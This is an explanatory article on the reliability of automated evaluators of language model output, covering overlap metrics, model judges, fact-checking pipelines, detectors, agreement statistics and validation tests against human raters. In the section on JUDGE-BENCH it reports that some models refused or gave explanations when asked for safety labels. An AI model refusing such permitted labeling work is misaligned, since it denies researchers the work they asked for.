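# The reliability of automated evaluation of language model outputs

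## What automated evaluators check and what makes them reliable

Automated evaluation uses software to judge text written by language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Google's search summaries. These models now produce far more text than people can read, so companies and researchers leave most of the checking to software. It scores answers, compares them in pairs, checks their claims against sources and estimates whether a person or a machine wrote them. An *automated evaluator* is any program that does one of these jobs, from a formula that counts matching words to a large model that writes out reasons for its verdict.

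One short answer shows how different the jobs are. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a Google search for the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of the results page, gave 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. The Overview linked to three websites: a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photographs but no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

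An automated evaluator can check whether an answer is good, whether it is true and supported by its links, or who wrote it, but a program built for one of these questions is of little help with the others. This answer is brief, clear and relevant, so a program that scores relevance and style could well give it full marks. Yet it is wrong by a year, and the Wikipedia page gives both the wrong year and the right one. On the results page, Google's label shows who wrote it, but a reader who found the same sentence on a travel site a month later would have no label to go by.

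### Two senses of authenticity

People call a text authentic in two senses. A text has *factual authenticity* if its claims are true and real sources support them. It has *authenticity of origin* if it comes from the person or organisation it seems to come from. A text can have either without the other, as when a student writes an essay full of mistakes or a machine writes an accurate encyclopedia entry that carries a human byline.

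Factual authenticity has two parts, whether a source supports a sentence and whether the sentence is true, and an evaluator may test either one without the other. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of support that an ordinary reader can apply. A sentence s is attributable to the passage P that a system cites for it if a typical hearer would affirm "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a system answers that George Harrison "was 25 years old". The evaluator first rewrites this as a sentence that stands alone, "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports this sentence, even though the reader has to subtract to get 25. The test doesn't cover whether P is correct, which Rashkin and colleagues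 leave to a separate check on the quality of the source.

When a source is wrong, a text can be faithful to it and still be false. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an album called *1989* whose title appears as *1988* in a source document. A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but false, and correcting it to "1989" makes it true but unfaithful. A program can check faithfulness using only the source, but to check truth it needs other evidence, such as an encyclopedia, a web search or another language model's memory, and each of these has errors of its own. The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) criticizes inconsistent definitions of the term and treats hallucination as separate from factuality. One of its categories is text that departs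 from the model's training data, whether or not that data was correct.

Checking whether an answer is correct can give a very different score from checking whether its cited sources support it. In early 2026, Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building evaluators, put questions to Google from SimpleQA, a set of some 4,000 short factual questions with known answers. One program compared each AI Overview with the known answer, and a second compared every claim in the Overview with the text that Google cited. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that 91% of 1,609 Overviews had the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and supported in every claim. Part of that gap arises because the correctness check covered only the fact in the question, while the support check covered every claim in the Overview.

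### How each kind of evaluator works

The oldest evaluators count how many word sequences (n-grams) the machine's text shares with a reference answer written by a person. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) explains the main difference between the two best-known formulas, BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for translation, measures precision, the share of the machine's n-grams that occur in the reference. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the machine's text. Both are fast and always give the same score for the same text and reference.

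Metrics that count matching single words can score a false sentence above a true one. If the reference is "The museum opened in May 1986", the false sentence "The museum opened in May 1987" scores 0.83 because five of its six words appear in the reference. The true sentence "Marley's house became a museum in spring 1986" scores only 0.38 because three of its eight words do.

*Trained classifiers* learn from examples instead of applying a formula. Developers collect texts that people have labeled, for instance as fluent or clumsy, or as harmful or harmless, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. The classifier can respond to meaning as well as wording, but it works best on texts similar to those it was trained on.

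A *model judge* is a language model that receives one or two texts, a criterion in plain words and perhaps a reference answer, and returns a score, a label or a preference between the two texts, often with an explanation. It needs no special training, though developers sometimes add it, and they can change its task by changing the instructions. This convenience explains much of the method's rise. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found model judges in fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Evaluation by people fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period.

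The older methods have not gone away. More than four in five of the translation papers in that collection report BLEU. Nor have judges simply pushed people out, since papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, after adjustment for year, task and venue. What is often missing is a comparison of the two: only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against people. (Yang and colleagues had language models read the papers for them. On a sample of 110 that people also read, models and people agreed in 95% of cases on whether a paper used a model judge.)

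*Fact-checking pipelines* chain several steps together, usually with a model judge at the end. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran one on about 7,500 Overviews from March and April 2026. A model first split each Overview into single claims and rewrote each claim so that it stood alone, with names in place of pronouns. It then compared every claim with the full text of the cited pages and chose one of five labels:

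- clear, if a page stated the claim outright;
- vague, if the pages supported it only in looser terms;
- ambiguous, if the pages conflicted;
- incorrect, if a page contradicted it;
- omitted, if no page addressed it.

One Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon. In the cited text, the mission looped around the Moon without entering orbit, so the pipeline labeled the claim incorrect. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% received one of the last three labels. The pipeline cannot check a claim that it never extracted, and human annotators found that its splitting step had missed about one fact in six.

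Oumi's pipeline found 33% of claims unsupported in the same product a few weeks earlier. Oumi used hard trivia questions, while Xu and colleagues used queries that were trending on Google. Oumi's judge also compared claims with only the short fragments that Google's links point to, whereas Xu and colleagues supplied whole pages, so a claim that rests on a paragraph further down the page could fail Oumi's check and pass theirs. It is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains, but a figure for "unsupported claims" is hard to interpret unless one knows what text the program was given.

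*Detectors* check whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Statistical detectors measure how probable a passage is according to a language model. One of them, DetectGPT, makes many small changes to the passage and measures the probability again. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) explains that machine-written text tends to sit near a local peak in probability, so most changes lower its probability, and that human text shows this pattern less. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine text. A third kind looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the developer of the writing model builds into the model's choice of words. Each method has preconditions, which *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) sets out. Statistical detectors need a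 reference model and get worse when the true author is an unknown model or someone has paraphrased the text. Classifiers become less accurate when the writing model or the subject changes. Watermarks require control over the writing model and cannot be added to text that already exists.

### Why errors cost more in an information system

Information systems such as search engines, encyclopedias, scholarly archives and question-answering services store, rank or serve text to people. An evaluator's error in a laboratory test spoils one entry in a table of results, but an error in an information system lets in a false text that other people and programs then build on. Search engines rank it, writers cite it, and developers collect it as training data for later models. A fact-checking pipeline that searches the web may even count it as support for the same false claim elsewhere.

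Elliott (2026) describes such a loop in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*. While finishing a story for the newsroom ProPublica, Elliott found material that suggested a major gap in the reporting. The material came from a feedback loop between the fictional website of a real company and a search engine's AI answers. The case shows why a second source is weaker evidence than it looks when a program may have produced it from the first, though a single case can't establish how common such loops are.

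The harm from wrong rejections is harder to notice, because readers can complain about a false article but never see an accurate one that a filter removed.

Developers also use judges to train models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists data labelling and feedback during training among the main uses of judges, along with scoring finished models. If a judge has a fixed preference for long answers, for example, a developer who trains a model on its verdicts passes that preference on to the model.

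### Reliability and validity

A model judge that always picks the first of two answers would give the same verdicts every time it was run on the same pairs in the same order, so it would score perfectly on the usual test of consistency. But if the order of the answers were random, it would pick the better one only half the time, no better than chance.

In the strict sense, *reliability* is giving the same verdict again under the same conditions, and *validity* is measuring what one set out to measure. A judge that always picks the first answer is completely reliable but not valid. Chehbouni and colleagues take the distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error a problem of validity. Repeating an evaluation therefore reduces only random error. Averaging ten verdicts from an erratic judge brings the result closer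 to its typical verdict, but averaging doesn't correct a judge that always picks the first answer.

Everyday usage of "reliability" is looser. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for instance, uses the word for accuracy, agreement, tests for bias and the quality of record-keeping. This is harmless as long as readers can tell which one a number refers to.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare the always-constant instrument to a thermometer stuck at one reading, and they propose a pair of measurements that would expose it. Call a judge J, a text x and an edited version of the text Tx. Then

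- S is the probability that J(x) = J(Tx) when the edit leaves the correct verdict as it was;
- R is the probability that J(x) ≠ J(Tx) when the edit changes the correct verdict.

A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both are useless, yet S and R average 0.5 for each, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting the two scores separately. They tested seven judges that had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. People, not models, determined which edits should change the verdict. At settings where the judges ignored harmless edits at least 90% of the time, they scored S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, which means they kept their verdict on about two thirds of the edits that called for a different one.

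An evaluation can also be invalid because a capable judge was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a system in which several language models work as a team. The study was meant to count falsehoods that a model asserted, but its judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including a model's report that a teammate had made a mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring, so a better judge model would not have helped. The miscount was larger in some experimental conditions than in others, which biased the study's intended comparison.

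*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking that a judge is consistent before comparing it with people. It estimates what share of the variation in a judge's scores reflects real differences in quality rather than measurement error, and takes 0.7 as the threshold for acceptable reliability. Checking consistency first makes sense because if a judge's verdicts change every time its instructions are reworded, there is no stable verdict to compare. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that this share depends on the texts as well as the judge. If the texts are all about equally good, there is little real variation in quality, so the share drops even if the judge is accurate.

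Zhu demonstrated the problem using a related statistic, KR-20, which measures whether the items on a checklist rank the answers consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were certain. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones, though they were this close partly by luck, because the model's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised its figure. The simulations are stronger evidence. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 is therefore a poor basis for trusting or rejecting a judge. Testing a judge requires correct labels to compare with its marks, or at least deliberate changes to its instructions.

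### One hundred answers, counted

Suppose a person and a model each judge the same 100 answers as good or bad. A sample that both have labelled is called a *calibration set*. With only two possible verdicts, the results fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Judge: good | Judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: good** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Person: bad** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

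They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, so *agreement* is 80%. But each rater marks 80% of the answers good, so they would often agree by chance. If their verdicts were independent, both would mark an answer good with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would mark it bad with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Agreement by chance is therefore 68%.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the room above chance the two raters fill:

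kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a person marks 80 of 100 answers good, a judge that marks all 100 good will agree with the person 80% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 80%, so kappa is 0.

Sensitivity and specificity show which way the judge errs, which agreement and kappa do not. Here "good" is the positive verdict, and the person's marks are treated as correct. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge marks good, which is 70 of 80, or 0.875. *Specificity* is the share of bad answers that it marks bad, which is 10 of 20, or 0.5. The *false-positive rate* is the share of bad answers that it marks good, also 0.5. This judge accepts most good answers but also half of the bad ones, so it might do for picking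 out promising drafts but would be poor at deciding what to admit to an archive.

*Precision* is the share of the judge's "good" verdicts that are right, here 70 of 80, or 0.875. It equals the sensitivity only because the person and the judge happened to mark the same number of answers good, and it changes with the share of good answers in the pool. If the same judge, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, grades 1,000 answers of which only 200 are good, it marks 175 of the good answers and 400 of the 800 bad ones as good. Precision falls to 0.30, since only 175 of the 575 "good" verdicts are right, and kappa falls to 0.22. A developer who tests a judge on mostly good answers and then uses it on material from the open web should expect a similar drop.

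Real evaluators' errors are often just as lopsided. Zhu's judge got 4.72% of its marks wrong overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. With "present" as the positive verdict, its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 89.6%. Nearly all the errors favoured the answer, so more answers would reach a given pass mark with this judge's marks than with correct ones.

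An evaluator's measured accuracy can change with the mix of cases in the test, even when they come from the same population. Xu and colleagues had people recheck 100 of their pipeline's verdicts, 20 for each of the five labels, and 98 matched. Both mistakes fell under the labels for supported claims, and one of those labels, "clear", accounts for 85% of the claims in the full data. Weighting the results by how often each label occurs there lowers the accuracy from 98% to 95.6%.

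### Why people set the standard, and how they fail it

All of these calculations treat one set of verdicts as correct, and in most studies those verdicts come from people. Human verdicts are almost unavoidable for qualities such as clarity or helpfulness, because the text is for human readers and nothing else defines what clear or helpful means. Rashkin and colleagues' test for support refers to a human hearer by design. To judge truth, a person can look things up and weigh one source against another. Authorship is an exception, because the best label is a record of how the text was produced, and a reader's opinion is a poor substitute for that record.

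Agreement with human raters is also weaker evidence of a model judge's reliability when the judge and the raters were given different tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that used SummEval, a widely used set of human-rated summaries, to validate model judges. The original raters had scored the fluency of five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. One paper gave its judge a different definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3, and another gave no definition. The third kept the original wording but labeled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Correlating the human scores with any of these judges' scores therefore compares ratings made under somewhat different instructions.

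Even with identical questions, human labels can be unreliable in two ways. First, people make mistakes. Google objected to Oumi's study partly because some of the "known" answers in SimpleQA are wrong. If 5 labels in 100 are wrong, an evaluator that makes no mistakes scores 95%, and one that repeats the labellers' errors is credited for them. Second, on matters of taste, two careful raters may disagree without either being wrong. If raters split 60 to 40 over which of two answers is better, a judge that agrees with the majority still disagrees with 40% of them, and no judge that gives a single verdict can do better.

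## How far model judges agree with human ratings of answers

Researchers test whether a model judge can replace human raters by having both rate the same answers and comparing the ratings. Depending on the study, the raters score each answer, label it, or choose the better of two. For labels and choices, researchers usually report the percentage of agreement or Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For scores, they usually report a correlation, which is 1 when the judge's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the human scores and 0 when the two are unrelated. A correlation is unaffected by a constant error, so a judge that gives every answer 20 points too many can still have a correlation of 1.

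Most later studies build on the one by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, on subjects from travel writing to algebra, and had six chatbots answer them. This set is MT-Bench. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and voted for one of them or for a tie. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared the same pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. On the first part of each question, agreement was as follows:

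| | Ties left out | Ties kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random choices | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, whether or not ties were counted, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong model judge is a promising alternative to human raters. But agreement was much higher when ties were left out. Leaving them out discards about a third of the votes, all from the pairs that the people or the judge found hardest to separate.

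Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. Zheng and colleagues ran a second comparison using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and pick the better reply. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time, GPT-3.5 83% and Claude 84%. With ties, agreement fell to 64% for GPT-4, 54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude. The two weaker judges gave a clear verdict less often, partly because they changed their choice when the order of the replies changed, and the calculation without ties ignored those cases.

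Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the chatbots were similar in strength, and almost always when they were most unequal. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, a model not trained as an assistant, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer comparing this month's version of a chatbot with last month's should expect agreement closer to 70%, because the two versions are nearly equal.

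### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, released between April 2024 and March 2026. It collected about 541,000 judgments on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 items, many on mathematics and coding, labelled with the objectively correct answer. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. "Exact match" in the table is the share of verdicts that match the label, excluding pairs that people called a tie.

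| Benchmark | Exact match, lowest to highest judge | Kappa, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.788 to 0.851 | 0.376 to 0.511 |
| JudgeBench | 0.645 to 0.964 | 0.271 to 0.875 |
| RewardBench | 0.829 to 0.956 | 0.616 to 0.898 |

The paper's main finding is that, on MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. They write that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

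Correcting for chance agreement does not explain a gap that large. If two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. If three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third and kappa rises to about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 with three verdicts would require the judge and the people to agree on only 65% of pairs, which is almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-4 with ties kept. The gap probably arises because the two columns cover different pairs. Exact match leaves out human ties, while kappa seems to be calculated on all three labels (A, B and tie).

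RewardBench offers a check because it has no ties and the researchers randomized the order of the answers. Chance agreement there should be close to 0.5, so kappa should be close to twice the exact match minus one. This holds to within about 0.04 for all 21 judges. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an exact match of 0.956, which gives a predicted kappa of 0.912, and its actual kappa is 0.898. On MT-Bench, the same formula gives 0.698 for this judge, but its actual kappa is 0.511. So roughly 15 of the 37 points between 0.85 and 0.48 come from chance and 22 from ties.

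Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined 120 MT-Bench items with labels from three experts. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, for a kappa of 0.49 (using a form of kappa for more than two raters). The best of the 21 judges, with kappas of about 0.5, therefore agree with expert preferences about as well as experts agree with one another. The worst have kappas about 0.11 below the experts' figure.

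This human ceiling probably also explains why newer models are barely better judges on MT-Bench, where three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. On JudgeBench, whose labels are based on facts about the answers rather than on preferences, their kappas rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606. A developer who measured only agreement with preferences would miss this improvement over two years.

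Judges also rank differently on different benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 15th to 7th. Many such changes in rank mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by an average of only 0.006 in kappa. But these two are far apart on JudgeBench, at 0.283 for Llama and 0.653 for Haiku. Someone choosing between them by MT-Bench score would have picked the worse judge of mathematical answers. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so the JudgeBench figures may understate what those models can do.

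### How agreement varies with the task

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) show in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that agreement between model judges and human raters varies widely. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items, and gave 11 models the original raters' instructions wherever these were available. The models are old, but no other study in this group covers as many kinds of task.

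On datasets with labels, GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28, but few datasets were close to that average. It was 0.84 for choosing which of two answers followed an instruction and −0.24 for rating the safety of chatbot conversations, where GPT-4o agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Most models agreed poorly with people on safety and toxicity. Bavaresco and colleagues attributed this partly to safety training, which led some models to refuse or offer explanations when asked for a label. They replaced each missing label with a random one, which pulls kappa towards 0 but cannot by itself make it negative.

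Disagreement between people explains only some of the low scores. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a human ceiling by comparing single raters with the combined verdict of all raters. GPT-4o scored 0.72 against a ceiling of 0.74 when judging whether summaries were faithful to their sources. It scored only 0.05 when labeling a set of conversations called Topical Chat, even though people applied those labels fairly consistently, with a ceiling of 0.58.

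On datasets with scores, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter standards. A judge that passed a test against non-expert ratings might therefore do worse at checking medical or legal text, where expert opinion is the standard.

Models also agreed with people more closely about human-written text than about machine-written text. The paper interprets this as a bias in models towards machine-written text. That may be right, but the difference could also come from the tasks, since models judged whether sentences were grammatical in the human-written datasets, for example, and rated translations in the machine-written ones. Either way, close agreement on human writing is weak evidence that a model can judge chatbot answers, which is what developers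 mostly use model judges for.

Asking the models to reason step by step, or giving them examples, did not systematically improve their agreement with human ratings. No model was best at everything, and two openly available models beat GPT-4o at judging summary quality, for instance.

### Judges that repeat themselves and are still wrong

A judge that gives the same verdict every time can look trustworthy, and repeatability is cheap to measure because it needs no human labels. Norman and colleagues measured it alongside *position bias*, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position as often as the second. Their measure is the distance from an even split:

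position bias = |P(the first answer wins) − 0.5|

Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992, and also the highest position bias, 0.192. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A model's family doesn't reliably predict this bias, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger relative of Flash, scored 0.002. Newer models didn't reliably avoid it either. Before testing the newest ones, Norman and colleagues predicted that three models designed to reason would have a bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

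Most judges were less consistent on harder questions. The median judge changed its verdict depending on the order of the answers on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, which fits its fall in the rankings, since a judge that cannot tell which proof is correct has little besides the layout to judge by. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from about 4% to 2%.

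The same audit found almost no preference for length. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, whereas studies from 2023 found strong effects. The audit used a single set of instructions and existing answers, whose length and quality may be correlated, so its result is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only length.

Small changes in the judge's instructions can also make its ratings unstable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests this by introducing typing errors, line breaks and synonyms into the instructions, none of which should affect the ratings. The paper sets one threshold for measurement error and another for how much the judge's scale shifts between versions of the instructions. None of its seven judges met both on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency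 and fluency of summaries but failed on coherence, where its scale shifted by nearly three times the permitted amount. A developer who validates a judge on one criterion and then adds another to the prompt has to validate it again.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports the widest gap between repeatability and agreement with people. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two small models that run on local hardware, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times. LLaMA gave exactly the same score each time for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Both scored the answers too high, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by almost 10.

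The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, well above either one's correlation with people. The judges must therefore share some errors, and a developer who took the second model's agreement as confirmation of the first would be overconfident. Their correlations with people were 0.592 and 0.678 on factual questions, but 0.076 and 0.130 on reasoning.

We can infer little about large current models from the size of this gap. Both judges are old and small, and all the answers came from GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. The human scores are also surprisingly uniform. The average correlation between pairs of raters is 0.967, compared with 0.41 to 0.77 in the four rating datasets that Calderon and colleagues describe.

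### Good answers accepted, bad answers missed

Leniency is a problem because model judges are often used mainly to catch bad answers. For the 2025 study *Beyond Consensus*, researchers at AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. According to the project's page, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

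Overall agreement can hide a judge's failure to catch invalid feedback. If 90 of 100 pieces of feedback are valid, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones agrees with people 89% of the time, while a program that accepts everything agrees 90% of the time. Kappa, at about 0.25, partly reveals the problem, but the share of invalid items caught shows it most clearly, and many studies do not report that share.

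Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge in the study, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. This seems to reflect a stricter threshold more than a better ability to tell valid feedback from invalid, though both may contribute. AICET also found that a model's ranking as a chatbot did not predict how well it caught errors.

These figures seem inconsistent with JudgeBench, where the best judges match the correct label about 96% of the time. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. On JudgeBench a judge sees a right and a wrong answer side by side, so a tendency to accept whatever it reads does not favour the wrong one. The Singapore judges saw one piece of feedback at a time and could approve every piece. Search engines and archives mostly work this way too, since they have to judge a text without a correct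 version beside it. However, the Singapore study covers a single task, and people labelled the feedback of only six of the 14 models, so the 25% figure cannot be assumed to apply to other material.

### Testing a judge against people who disagree

When people disagree, comparing a judge with the majority sets a standard that no individual rater meets. An accuracy of 68% might be poor on one task and better than a typical expert's on another. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask whether the judge matches the group at least as well as one of its own members does. Their alternative annotator test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items.

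1. Set aside one person, here called j.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as j.
3. Count the items on which the judge's share is at least as high as j's. As a fraction of all items, this is the judge's advantage, ρ(judge). Do the same in reverse to get ρ(j). Items with equal shares count for both.
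4. Test statistically whether ρ(judge) > ρ(j) − ε. The allowance ε reflects that human labels cost more, and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for casual online workers.
5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ann, Ben and the model judge mark an answer "good", and Carl marks it "bad". When the judge is compared with Carl, it agrees with both Ann and Ben while he agrees with neither, so the item counts for the judge. When the judge is compared with Ann, both agree with Ben but not Carl, so the item counts for both.

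The allowance makes the test lenient in one respect. If an expert's advantage is 0.90, the judge's only needs to be reliably above 0.70. A judge that passes is therefore good enough given its price, but may still be worse than the expert.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier. With plain instructions, nearly all the models passed for questions about how news articles frame climate change, but none passed for MT-Bench or SummEval's news summaries. With four worked examples in the prompt, two models passed for SummEval. In the dataset of skin lesion images, every model tested passed for questions about colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

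The failure on MT-Bench seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 matched people on the same benchmark. Much of the conflict arises because Zheng and colleagues compared two average agreement rates, whereas the alternative annotator test requires a statistically significant result against each person separately. That was hard to achieve on the MT-Bench sample because each item had about two raters, so setting one aside often left only one person to compare against. GPT-4o did at least as well as the person set aside on 77% of items but won against none of the three. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge is unlikely to pass when raters are inconsistent, so failure on a task like this one is weak evidence that the judge is worse than people.

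The test also requires the same people to rate many items, which rules out most crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each, then swaps one label per item for the judge's and recalculates how well the labels agree. At the default setting, the swap may raise disagreement by at most 10%. If agreement between people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by 0.04, to 0.56, after the swap. The judge passes if agreement stays above that limit in at least 95% of the draws.

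Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. When the researchers tried several prompts for each judge and kept the best, the judges passed in 95, or 47%. The higher figure somewhat overstates how well the judges did, because each extra prompt gave them another chance to pass by luck. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the dataset, and about 100 items were often enough to determine whether it did.

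Omar and colleagues advise against running the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because raters then share hardly any common opinion for a judge to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters, because the test draws from the whole pool. An organisation that cares whether a judge reflects the views of older readers, for example, has to test the judge against that group's ratings separately.

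### Answers with more than one defensible rating

Both tests still assume that each person has one verdict per item, but on some items a careful rater would accept two. A sarcastic remark, for example, could reasonably count as offensive or harmless, depending on how the rater reads the guidelines. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that such items can change which judge wins a comparison. The paper divides the design of a comparison into three choices: how to collect ratings from people, how to combine them, and how to measure a judge's agreement with the result.

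An invented example shows how much the first choice can matter. Of 100 comments, 60 are clear and 40 could fairly be called either offensive or harmless. The form allows only one answer, and the raters all pick "harmless" for the unclear comments. Judge A gets 50 of the clear comments right and calls all the unclear ones harmless. Judge B gets 58 of the clear comments right but calls 25 of the unclear ones offensive.

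| | Raters must pick one label | Raters may pick every label they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 90% |
| Judge B | 73% | 98% |

A developer using the first form would choose judge A, even though it makes five times as many real mistakes as judge B. Judge B ranks lower only because it interprets unclear comments differently from the raters, who would have accepted its interpretation if the form had let them say so.

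Combining the ratings can lose information in a similar way. If six of ten people call a comment offensive, a majority vote records it as offensive and discards the other four ratings. The third choice then determines whether a judge gets the top score for repeating the majority or for estimating that opinion is split 60 to 40. In the paper's experiments, the judge that common validation methods ranked best performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by accounting for these effects.

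Letting raters mark more than one label takes little extra work, but it cannot fix older benchmarks, because their raters gave only one label per item and nobody recorded which others they would have accepted.

### Why judges agree, and which cases they find hard

Agreement with human ratings doesn't show why a model judge reached its verdicts. Bavaresco and colleagues caution that people and models may agree because they share a bias. If both are swayed by confident prose, they will agree about confident answers even when those answers are wrong.

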